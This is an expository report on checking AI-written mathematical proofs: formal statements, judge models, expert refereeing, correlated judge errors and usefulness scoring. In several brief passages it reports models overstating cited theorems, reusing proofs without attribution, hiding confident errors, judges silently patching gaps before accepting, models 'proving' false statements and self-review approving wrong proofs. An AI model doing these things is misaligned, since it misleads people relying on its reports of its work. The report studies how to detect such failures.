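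Some errors show up only when someone tries to derive other results from the statement. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every odd number from 9 upwards is the sum of three odd primes, because subtracting 3 leaves an even number of at least 6. This derivation fails with the truncated version, which gives two primes whose sum may be too small. The formal Kepler statement would fail a similar test if someone tried to derive a bound with one constant for all packings. A failed derivation does not prove that the statement is wrong, but it shows where to look. Proving that at least one object satisfies all the theorem's hypotheses is also worthwhile, because contradictory hypotheses imply any conclusion.

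A second person or model can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and the checker can then compare the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues object that the new translation may itself be unfaithful, and models do make a relevant kind of mistake. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to restate theorems in the language of a neighbouring field. For example, every vector space has a basis, but the same sentence about modules, which are more general, is false unless the scalars form a field. When models moved to the more general language, 60.6% of their versions covered more objects than the original. Models told to state every hypothesis they needed did so more often, but they also kept hypotheses that had become redundant.

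A Lean statement lists its hypotheses explicitly, so translation out of Lean may go better than this. Readers should still compare the hypotheses one by one, since a missing condition is easy to overlook in a fluent sentence.

Someone can also formalise the original claim again, independently, and then try to derive each formal statement from the other. Wang and colleagues mention a method, BEq+, that attempts these derivations automatically. If it finds both derivations, the statements are equivalent; if not, the question remains open. The derivations should be short and must not use the finished proof, because any two theorems that have been proved imply each other, whatever they are about.

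The best protection is to write the statement before anyone has seen a proof. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, recommends that a person set the target, AI help with the search, and only the kernel check the proof. AlphaProof Nexus worked this way on the Erdős problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reports that the system took its target theorem from Formal Conjectures and could edit only marked parts of the file. It could add definitions and lemmas and fill in an answer such as true or false, but it could not change the question. A statement written in advance may still be wrong, as the conjectures settled only "as written" show, but nobody has adjusted it to fit a proof.

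## Grading a written proof with people and language models

Most proofs that language models write are only prose, with no code for a proof assistant to compile or a computer algebra system to evaluate. Journals and competitions rely on experts to read such proofs. Developers with thousands of proofs to grade increasingly use language models as judges, and the quality of the grades depends heavily on what the judge receives along with the proof.

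### How to set up a judge model

Suppose a model has tried to solve Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, no repeated roots and $P(0) \neq 0$. For some $k$ between 1 and $n-1$, every real polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has at least one coefficient equal to 0. The task is to prove that $P$ has a nonreal root.

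The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. Up to a constant factor, $P$ is then $(x+r_1)\cdots(x+r_n)$. Let $P_i$ be the same product without the factor $x+r_i$. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a marking scheme that divides the seven points roughly like this:

| Step | Points |
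| --- | --- |
| Reduce the problem to the case $n = k+1$ | 1 |
| Each $P_i$ has a zero in one of $n-2$ inner positions, and there are $n$ of them, so two, say $P_1$ and $P_2$, have a zero coefficient at the same power $x^m$ | 2 |
| Let $Q$ be the product of the other $n-2$ factors, with coefficients $b_j$. Then $r_2b_m + b_{m-1} = 0$ and $r_1b_m + b_{m-1} = 0$, so $b_m = b_{m-1} = 0$ | 2 |
| With two neighbouring zero coefficients, $Q$ cannot have only distinct real roots, because its derivative of order $m-1$ would have a double root at 0 | 2 |

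The third step works only if $r_1 \neq r_2$. This is true because $P$ has no repeated roots, but a proof that doesn't mention it loses a point. A solution with a flawed argument for the last step gets at most 5 points, and one that stops after the second step gets at most 3.

A judge that returns only yes or no must either accept or reject a proof that earns six points out of seven. Researchers set different passing scores, so two studies can report different error rates for judges that behave identically.

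Whoever sets up the judge also chooses what material to give it. Competitions supply a reference solution and often a marking scheme, but neither exists for a new theorem. The judge may grade the proof once, or several times with the results averaged or decided by vote. Some set-ups have the judge list the errors first and assign a grade in a second pass. Others have it read from the start and stop at the first step that fails, which gives a person one specific objection to check.

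### Marking schemes and reference solutions

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a dataset for comparing these designs. It contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, with three solutions to each problem, one each by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Five experts then graded the 435 solutions from 0 to 7, using the schemes as guides so that a valid proof by another route could still get full marks. When two of them graded the same solution, their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

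Six models then graded the solutions under four conditions. The table gives the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, in points:

| Judge | Reference and scheme | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
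| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

A marking scheme helped the judges much more than a reference solution did. Five of the six judges did slightly better with the scheme alone than with both, though some of those differences are too small to mean much. With neither, every judge's scores were too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. Grading research is closest to this last condition, because nobody has written a scheme for it.

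The final version, ProofGrader, gives a strong model both documents and combines several runs. Its average error was 0.926 points. Ma and colleagues also used it to choose the best of 16 proofs of the same problem. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a naive yes/no judge and 4.62 for those chosen using human scores. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the yes/no judge and the human scores. A scale has an advantage here because a yes/no judge cannot rank two proofs if it accepts both.

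However, choosing the best of 16 proofs is easier than checking whether a proof is correct. If all 16 are wrong, a good selector still returns one of them. Even the human choices averaged well below full marks, so many of the sets probably contained no complete proof. ProofGrader's results do not include a false acceptance rate, and an average error of almost a point is too large to separate complete proofs from nearly complete ones.

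All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. Newer systems write far better proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes one, built on the Nemotron models, that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its developers' two model verifiers had estimated about 32. The verifiers' scores matched the official ones on the four complete solutions but were too high on Problems 3 and 6, where the proofs earned one point each.

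### Proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) controlled which mistakes their solutions contained, whereas a dataset of model-written proofs contains whatever mistakes the models happened to make. They started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and added subtle errors, each designed to lose particular points in the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions.

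They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two graders' scores, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average expected if their scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the differences are squared, one four-point difference counts as much as sixteen one-point differences.

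Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. They gave the same score on 58% of the solutions and were within a point of each other on 85%. Even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, none of the 14 judge models reached 0.70, a threshold that some educational researchers accept for automatic scoring. Without those materials, the best judge reached 0.53. Taking the most frequent grade from 16 runs improved agreement by only about 5% over a single run.

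With the full materials and 16 votes, Kimi K2.5 graded these solutions about 2.2 points too high on average, and Gemini 3 Pro about 1.4 points too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them about 0.6 points too low, but agreed best with the experts among the four models that Ospanov and colleagues analysed in most detail. A few smaller models did worse with the reference solution than without it, because they could not follow it and produced irrelevant criticism.

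Ospanov and colleagues propose a different procedure, MABGrader. The model first writes a defence of each of the eight possible grades. The same model then rates how fair one of these grades is, on a scale from 1 to 5, and repeats this step for a total of 16 ratings. An algorithm from gambling theory chooses which grade to rate next, favouring those with high ratings or few ratings so far. Compared with voting under ProofGrader's instructions, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution, so it cannot be used for new theorems.

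Planting errors in a proof makes it clear exactly what a judge missed. But a polished official solution with one planted error may not resemble a proof that a model got wrong, and 48 solutions to six problems are a small sample. Ospanov and colleagues also report agreement and bias, but no false acceptance rate.

### Yes/no verdicts from large and small models

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that see only the problem and the proof and must answer correct or incorrect, which is the setting that matters most for new results. The study used three collections of Olympiad proofs with human grades. In the two collections with a seven-point scale, only a 7 counted as correct.

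Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. The reported values ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's false acceptance and false rejection rates therefore average 12.3%. If both were 12.3% and a fifth of the proofs were correct, only 64% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

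Most of the gap between large and small models comes from small models accepting more wrong proofs. Naik and colleagues found that the small models' false acceptance rates were on average 13.3 percentage points higher, while the average difference in false rejection rates was 1.1 points. The paper calls an accepted wrong proof a "false negative" because it treats finding an error as the positive result. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

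The instructions also made a large difference. A prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but mainly by making them reject correct proofs. Choosing a prompt by false acceptances alone would have favored this one, even though it lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in the wrong proofs that judges accepted. In one, the judge repeats the faulty step in its own analysis and agrees with it. In the other, the judge identifies a missing justification, supplies one itself, and then accepts the proof as if the justification had been there all along. *OpenProblemBench* forbids its judges to do this, but an instruction may not be enough. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts instead tells the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair needed any real change.

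An automated search found 12 such prompts. One tells the model to concentrate on the first error, another to look for conclusions that do not follow, and a third to try small counterexamples on every lemma. With all 12, the open model GPT-OSS-120B identified all but 3 of the errors in 140 wrong proofs (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). The strictest single prompt found only 108. GPT-5 Mini had marked where the errors were, and people checked 15 of its 140 annotations. The prompts also rejected too many correct proofs to be used alone, with false rejection rates of up to 37.3%.

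A second search therefore aimed at balanced accuracy. The resulting judge makes 12 calls to the model, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the larger models. This is fairly convincing evidence that, on competition problems, a small model with good instructions can judge proofs about as well as a large one from early 2026. But neither is a reliable check, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used for comparison.

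Human graders also make mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues put agreement between people on yes/no grades at about 90.4%, based on the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs that people graded in 2025. If two graders make mistakes equally often and independently, 90.4% agreement means that each is wrong about 5% of the time. Some of a judge model's measured errors are therefore cases where the model was right and the human label was wrong.

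### Searching for the first error

A judge that names the first wrong step can be caught out if the step is fine. This makes the search for a first error attractive, but judges can mistake an unfamiliar step for a wrong one. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, demonstrate the problem with linear equations. A standard solution of $4x + 7 = 2x - 5$ subtracts $2x$ from both sides, then 7, and finds $x = -6$. An equally valid solution first doubles everything:

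$$8x + 14 = 4x - 10, \qquad 4x = -24, \qquad x = -6.$$

An exact program had checked every step, so there was no doubt about the right verdict. Three small open models had to say whether the answer was right, whether all the steps were valid, and where the first error was. On valid solutions, they gave these false rejection rates:

| Judge | Standard solutions | Unusual solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
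| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B also accepted 28% of the unusual solutions that contained an error but only 24% of the valid ones, so a solution it accepted was slightly less likely to be valid than one it rejected. Using seven votes did not help, as it then accepted only 19% of the valid unusual solutions. The three models were also asked to identify the first error in each unusual solution, or to say that there was none. They answered correctly only 14% to 24% of the time.

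Training on unusual solutions changed which mistakes the judge made. After one form of training, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 95% of the valid solutions, but it also accepted 43% of those that had a wrong step but a correct final answer, up from 28%.

The results show that a judge can score extremely well on textbook solutions and fail as soon as the presentation changes, which matters because new proofs are often unusual. They don't give an error rate for a current frontier model on a research proof, because the tests used small models and school algebra, where a CAS would settle every case.

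### Why wrong proofs are hard to catch

A wrong proof from a language model can be harder to spot than one from a weak student, which tends to look wrong. IMProofBench, a 2025 benchmark of research-level problems, found that models often produced arguments with a single hidden error, stated as confidently as the correct steps around it. A reader who checks most of the steps can still miss the error.

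The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that models cite published results but present them as stronger than they are. A reader who recognises a theorem's name may not look up its exact hypotheses. Litt contrasts the models with students, who make errors but are "definitely not trying to make errors".

Checking citations is laborious even when the mathematics is right. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a problem on which three AI systems adapted a proof that the problem's author had published for a related question. Several solutions reused that proof's terminology and even its labels line by line without citing it. The mathematics could pass, but referees would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism.

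A judge model that has only the text will also struggle to tell a standard result from an invented one. Jenne's team, whose study of random conjectures is described below, let its proof reviewers search the web for the exact statement and hypotheses of any specialised theorem. *OpenProblemBench* permits source checks and targeted recomputation for the same reason. Its judges first list everything the problem requires, which makes a long, competent argument about something else less likely to pass.

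### How First Proof's experts graded research problems

First Proof began in February 2026 with ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. *First Proof* (2026) explains that its authors posted the answers in encrypted form so that others could try the questions before seeing the solutions. The authors did not grade the attempts, but people discussed them on a forum, and opinions changed. OpenAI first believed that its model had probably solved Problem 2, then decided that the proof was wrong after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) gives five of its ten attempts a high chance of being correct. Litt estimated that the models together had solved perhaps eight problems, while producing "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

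The second round, in June, used formal refereeing. Four systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 solutions. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could ask one another for mathematical clarification but had to reach their own judgments. Editors then combined the reports on each solution into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject.

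The difficult distinction was between minor and major revisions. If a proof contained an error or a gap, referees were to call the revision minor and pass the proof if they were so confident a competent mathematician could repair it that they did not need to see the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof passed however badly it was written. Anyone who grades model proofs could use this rule to decide whether a nearly correct proof should pass.

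Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that no single system had a 70% success rate, since different systems solved different problems.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* excludes proofs on which the referees disagreed and builds a test for judge models from other proofs, using the referees' reports to mark where each error is. A judge model that rejects a wrong proof for an invented reason gets no credit for finding the error.

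The third round took place in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty experts graded five systems on ten further problems, this time with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores run from −1 to 1, a score of 0.5 or more counts as correct, and a system that submits nothing gets 0. The base models in the table are from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

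| System | Main models used | Problems correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

As in the second round, a proof counts as "correct" even if it has small errors that a reader can easily fix. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model alone, so building a larger system around a model can also do harm, or at least fail to help.

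ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in June, but both the problems and the scoring had changed, so it is hard to say how much of this was progress. Exposition remained poor. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

Negative scores were meant to stop systems from submitting guesses. If a correct proof scored 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would be worthwhile only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Siege withheld five of its ten solutions, and three of the five it submitted were correct. IMProofBench found in 2025 that models rarely abstained. They can evidently do so now if the set-up rewards it, though two wrong proofs out of five is still a high rate for a system that could have withheld them.

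This kind of grading is the best available for prose proofs, but it takes a lot of expert time. The October meeting needed thirty experts for two days to grade at most 45 solutions. OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts would need 16 such meetings, even if the papers were no longer than First Proof's. The developers of Ansatz, a system that attempted the same ten problems separately, used a language model to compare its results with the published answers. They call the grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews", so the grades are not comparable to the referees' scores.

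### Randomly sampled conjectures

First Proof's organisers choose problems they know have short proofs. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested language models on ordinary conjectures. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 papers at random, and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures left unresolved. GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained and was given the earlier attempts to build on.

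The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved. A new instance of the model that produced each result reviewed it, and 84% passed. No experts graded the results.

The reviewer of a proof had to follow a detailed audit form. It began with one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Verified proof | The argument proves the conjecture, apart from minor routine details that the reviewer lists |
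| Invalid proof | A substantive step is false or unjustified, a case is missing, or the argument proves something else |
| Disproved statement | The reviewer has a rigorous counterexample to the conjecture as written |
| Inconclusive | The reviewer can find neither a decisive fault nor enough information to confirm the proof |

The reviewer then had to restate the claim with all its hypotheses, summarise the strategy without improving it, and list the decisive steps it had checked. If the proof was invalid, the reviewer had to identify the earliest decisive failure and explain why nothing later repaired it. It also had to list every detail it had filled in, and separate the outside results it had verified from those it had only seen claimed. These last two entries are the most useful part of the form because they show the gap-filling that Naik and colleagues observed, so a person can decide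 whether a "routine" detail was really routine.

Counterexamples had their own form. An important difference is that an object can still violate the conjecture even if the model's explanation contains a mistake. The reviewer had to return to the original definitions, check every hypothesis, and recompute the quantities that determine whether the object violates the conjecture.

Even with a good form, the reviewer was not independent, because it was the same model as the solver and the two may share misconceptions, as Jenne and colleagues acknowledge. All 17 results from the third attempt passed review. They may all be right, or GPT-6 Astra Pro may be poor at finding its own errors, and the pass rate alone can't show which. When mathematicians checked the proofs that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had approved in its own review, they found fewer than a third technically correct. Aletheia used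 older models and worked on harder problems, so that figure doesn't transfer to this study, but it is a good reason not to read 84% as the share of correct results. Jenne and colleagues also warn against treating the 84% as a rate of newly solved problems.

Many of the counterexamples were correct but uninteresting. One used the trivial group, which has a single element, and another used a graph with a single vertex. The author had probably left out a condition in these cases because it seemed obvious. The reviewing model classed about 60% of the verified counterexamples from the first two attempts as standard examples that a specialist would try early. The review form had a separate question about whether the conjecture's author had plausibly meant to exclude the case. A judge that checks only logical correctness would not detect such an omission, just as a proof assistant does not detect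 that a formal statement is wrong.

Older models sometimes claimed to prove false statements. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, asks models to prove competition statements that have been altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model then tested, produced a supposed proof about 29% of the time. The newer models in Jenne and colleagues' study readily argued against conjectures and produced many counterexamples, but they had been instructed not to assume a conjecture was true and told that "unresolved" was an acceptable outcome. BrokenMath did not give models these instructions, so the new results do not show how often GPT-6 Astra Pro would "prove" a false statement if simply asked for a proof. They do suggest that asking for a proof or a disproof, and allowing the model to give up, is an easy precaution.

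The unresolved attempts were the most misleading to read. They typically contained five to eight statements with proofs and made a solution seem close, but a later attempt sometimes showed that a central inequality in an earlier one was false. Neither an attempt's length nor the number of results it claimed to prove predicted whether the next model would succeed.

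## Judging a result when nobody knows the answer

Sometimes a result has no exact test and no formal proof, and no expert has had time to read it. Indirect evidence can still make it more or less credible. Several attempts or several models may give the same answer. The result may hold in cases that people already understand, or help to solve related problems whose answers are known. None of this is a reliable check, and agreement between attempts or models is often much weaker evidence than it seems.

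### Agreement between repeated attempts

The easiest way to get evidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. This relies on mistakes scattering across many wrong answers while correct attempts agree on the right one. It also requires a short answer that a program can compare. Son and colleagues left this kind of voting out of their comparison of methods for research problems because the validity of a research solution often doesn't depend on a single such answer.

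Voting fails when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. With a thousand attempts, that wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. The questions came from AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The rank correlation between agreement among the answers and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its GPQA entries, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those entries. It repeated its answers more often than the smaller GPT-4.1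 mini but was no more accurate.

Agreement was more informative on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers are less likely to match by chance. But even in the fifth of runs with the most agreement, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that the majority answer was right between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and test. On the hardest questions, voting made no difference or reduced accuracy. Current models would do much better on these tests, but an open problem may likewise be beyond what they can reliably solve.

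### Agreement between different models

Asking different models should help if their mistakes differ, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or are both accurate. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about twice as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting could not have found the right answer to those problems, because no model proposed it. Some of the 17 may instead have a faulty reference answer, which would also make every model appear to fail.

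The same problem affects judge models. In the running example, a fifth of the proofs are right, and a judge accepts 90% of right proofs and 15% of wrong ones. If two judges err independently, they both accept the same proof in 81% of cases when it is right and 2.25% when it is wrong. Requiring both to accept therefore raises the probability that an accepted proof is right from 60% to 90%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the second verdict repeats the first and the probability stays at 60%.

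Most pairs of judges are somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the probability that two judges both accept a wrong claim. If their false acceptance rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With the rates above, and the same correlation on right proofs, the results are:

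| Correlation between errors | Wrong proofs that both accept | Probability that a proof both accept is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 3.5% | 85% |
| 0.26 | 5.6% | 79% |
| 0.36 | 6.8% | 75% |
| 1 | 15% | 60% |

The averages of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models on simple true or false claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Choosing models from different families helped even less than the table suggests. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families, and another way of reading the activations reversed the order. Each judge's accuracy mattered at least as much as how closely the judges' errors matched.

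Some shared errors can be detected without knowing any answers. For example, one can ask each judge separately whether a series converges and whether it diverges. If two judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim. The share of such cases is a lower bound on the share of false claims that both accept. This bound can be far too low, because it misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

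Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. These tasks are not mathematics, and "right" meant agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so the exact figures may not carry over.

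Running one judge again and again has a further weakness, which Han (2026) works out in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. A wrong proof that has survived several rounds is likely to be the kind that fools this judge, so each further round adds less evidence. If 5% of wrong proofs fool it every time and a fifth of all proofs are right, no number of rounds can raise the probability above

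$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 83\%,$$

even if the judge never rejects a right proof. If it does sometimes reject right proofs, further rounds can even lower the probability, because they may remove right proofs faster than the remaining wrong ones. Han's results are theoretical, but there is at least one striking example in practice. Nie and colleagues report that their verifier found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory, after human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it.

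### Checking oneself, one's family and other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, including school and competition mathematics. The paper compared how models check their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from models in other families. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the running example, the gain is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points.

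Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Checkers accepted errors more readily when a solution's wording and content were closer to what they would have written.

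Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from a second look because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Gorbett and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixing families, but their models judged fixed claims that neither model had written. In Lu and colleagues' study, the checker read a solution that another model had produced, and a familiar argument could mislead it. So it makes sense to choose a checker from a different family than the model that wrote the proof, but two checkers from different families are not necessarily independent.

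### Special cases and limits

A general claim can be tested on cases where the answer is already known. Son and colleagues quote a wrong solution to a problem about counting trees, which are connected networks without loops, on points numbered 1 to $n$. The solution relies on the claim that every such tree comes from a smaller one by adding point $n$ in one of two ways, both of which give the new point one or two connections. This fails for four points, because point 4 can be connected to each of the other three, which gives it three connections.

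Limits can catch errors that a single special case misses. Suppose a model gives $\pi(a+b)$ as the perimeter of an ellipse with half-axes $a$ and $b$. For a circle, where $a = b$, this gives the correct $2\pi a$. But as $b$ shrinks to 0, the ellipse flattens into a line segment of length $2a$ traced twice, so its perimeter approaches $4a$. The formula approaches $\pi a$ instead, so it must be wrong.

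A formula can also pass all these tests and still be false. Consider

$$L = 4\,(a^s + b^s)^{1/s}, \qquad s = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(\pi/2)} \approx 1.535.$$

The formula for the perimeter of an ellipse with semi-axes $a$ and $b$ is symmetric in $a$ and $b$, doubles when both double, and gives exactly $2\pi a$ for a circle ($b = a$) and $4a$ for a segment ($b = 0$). But at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ it gives 9.704, while the true perimeter is 9.688. The exponent $s$ was chosen to make the formula exact for the circle and the segment, so its accuracy there is no evidence that it is correct for the ellipses in between.

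A language model can do the same thing if it has the special cases while searching for a formula. If every right result and half of the wrong ones pass a test, passing raises the probability that a result is right from 20% to only 33% in the running example. The best tests are ones the model did not have when it produced the result.

### Usefulness on related problems

Son and colleagues' "consequence-based utility" tests whether a solution helps a model to solve similar problems whose answers are known. The method has four steps:

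1. Choose related questions that need the same main idea as the original one and have known answers. In the study, the mathematician who wrote each problem also wrote up to two variants, which were meant to become straightforward to anyone who understood the original.
2. Give a solver model the original question, one candidate solution and one related question, and ask it to answer the related question.
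3. Compare its answer with the known one, and repeat. The study used 64 attempts for each candidate.
4. Score the candidate by the share of correct answers, averaged over the related questions, and rank the candidates by score.

In symbols, if $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of related questions and $T$ is the number of attempts at each, the score of a candidate $C$ is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|\,T}\sum_{Q^* \in \mathcal{N}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(Q^*),$$

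where $v_t(Q^*)$ is 1 if attempt $t$ at question $Q^*$ gave the right answer and 0 otherwise.

The problem whose answer is 11504, mentioned at the start of this report, shows why this can work. It asks for a number attached to the symmetry group $D_8$, and the correct solution counts certain subsets of the group, called left cells. The wrong solution counted irreducible representations instead and got 170. One related question asks for the corresponding number for the group $E_7$. A solver that follows the wrong solution would again count representations and probably get this question wrong too.

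The researchers collected 70 original problems and 122 variants, paying about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. Each original had nine model-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect. They compared the new scores with those from judge models and from reward models, which are trained to rate answers. To keep the comparison fair, each judge also ran 64 times.

| Model used | Top-ranked solution correct: as judge | By usefulness | Separation of right from wrong: as judge | By usefulness |
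| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8 | 76.2 |

On the separation scale, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best reward model reached 67.9. The new method was also much fairer to the experts' own solutions, which tend to be terse. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 49% of problems when it acted as a judge, compared with 83% when it scored by usefulness.

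To see where the two approaches differed, the researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had rated above average and the new method had rated below average. About 71% skipped steps a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning. A judge can rate a polished solution highly even when it is missing a step, but such a solution is of little help to a solver.

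The related questions must be hard enough that the solver needs help, and easy enough that help makes a difference. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B picked a correct solution 93.5% of the time when it acted as a judge and 85.6% when it chose by usefulness, probably because it could often solve the related questions whatever solution it was shown. Writing the questions also takes a lot of work. The researchers tried two automatic methods, one based on theorems in related papers and one in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions. Choosing by usefulness was much more accurate than judging with both methods, but this is much weaker evidence than the results on the expert-written set, because the answers came from agreement among three models and a judge model decided which solutions were correct.

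The method's biggest limitation is that it ranks solutions without verifying them, so even the top one may be wrong. A solution with the right idea and an error in its final calculation could score well, while a correct proof that relies on a trick specific to one problem could score badly. Son and colleagues also leave open problems to future work, since related questions are harder to find for them and outcomes are harder to confirm.

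### Spending a limited budget of expensive checks

Indirect evidence is most useful for deciding which results deserve a laborious check, such as an expert's reading or a formalisation. Quick tests that can refute a result should come first, because one failed special case can save an expert days of work.

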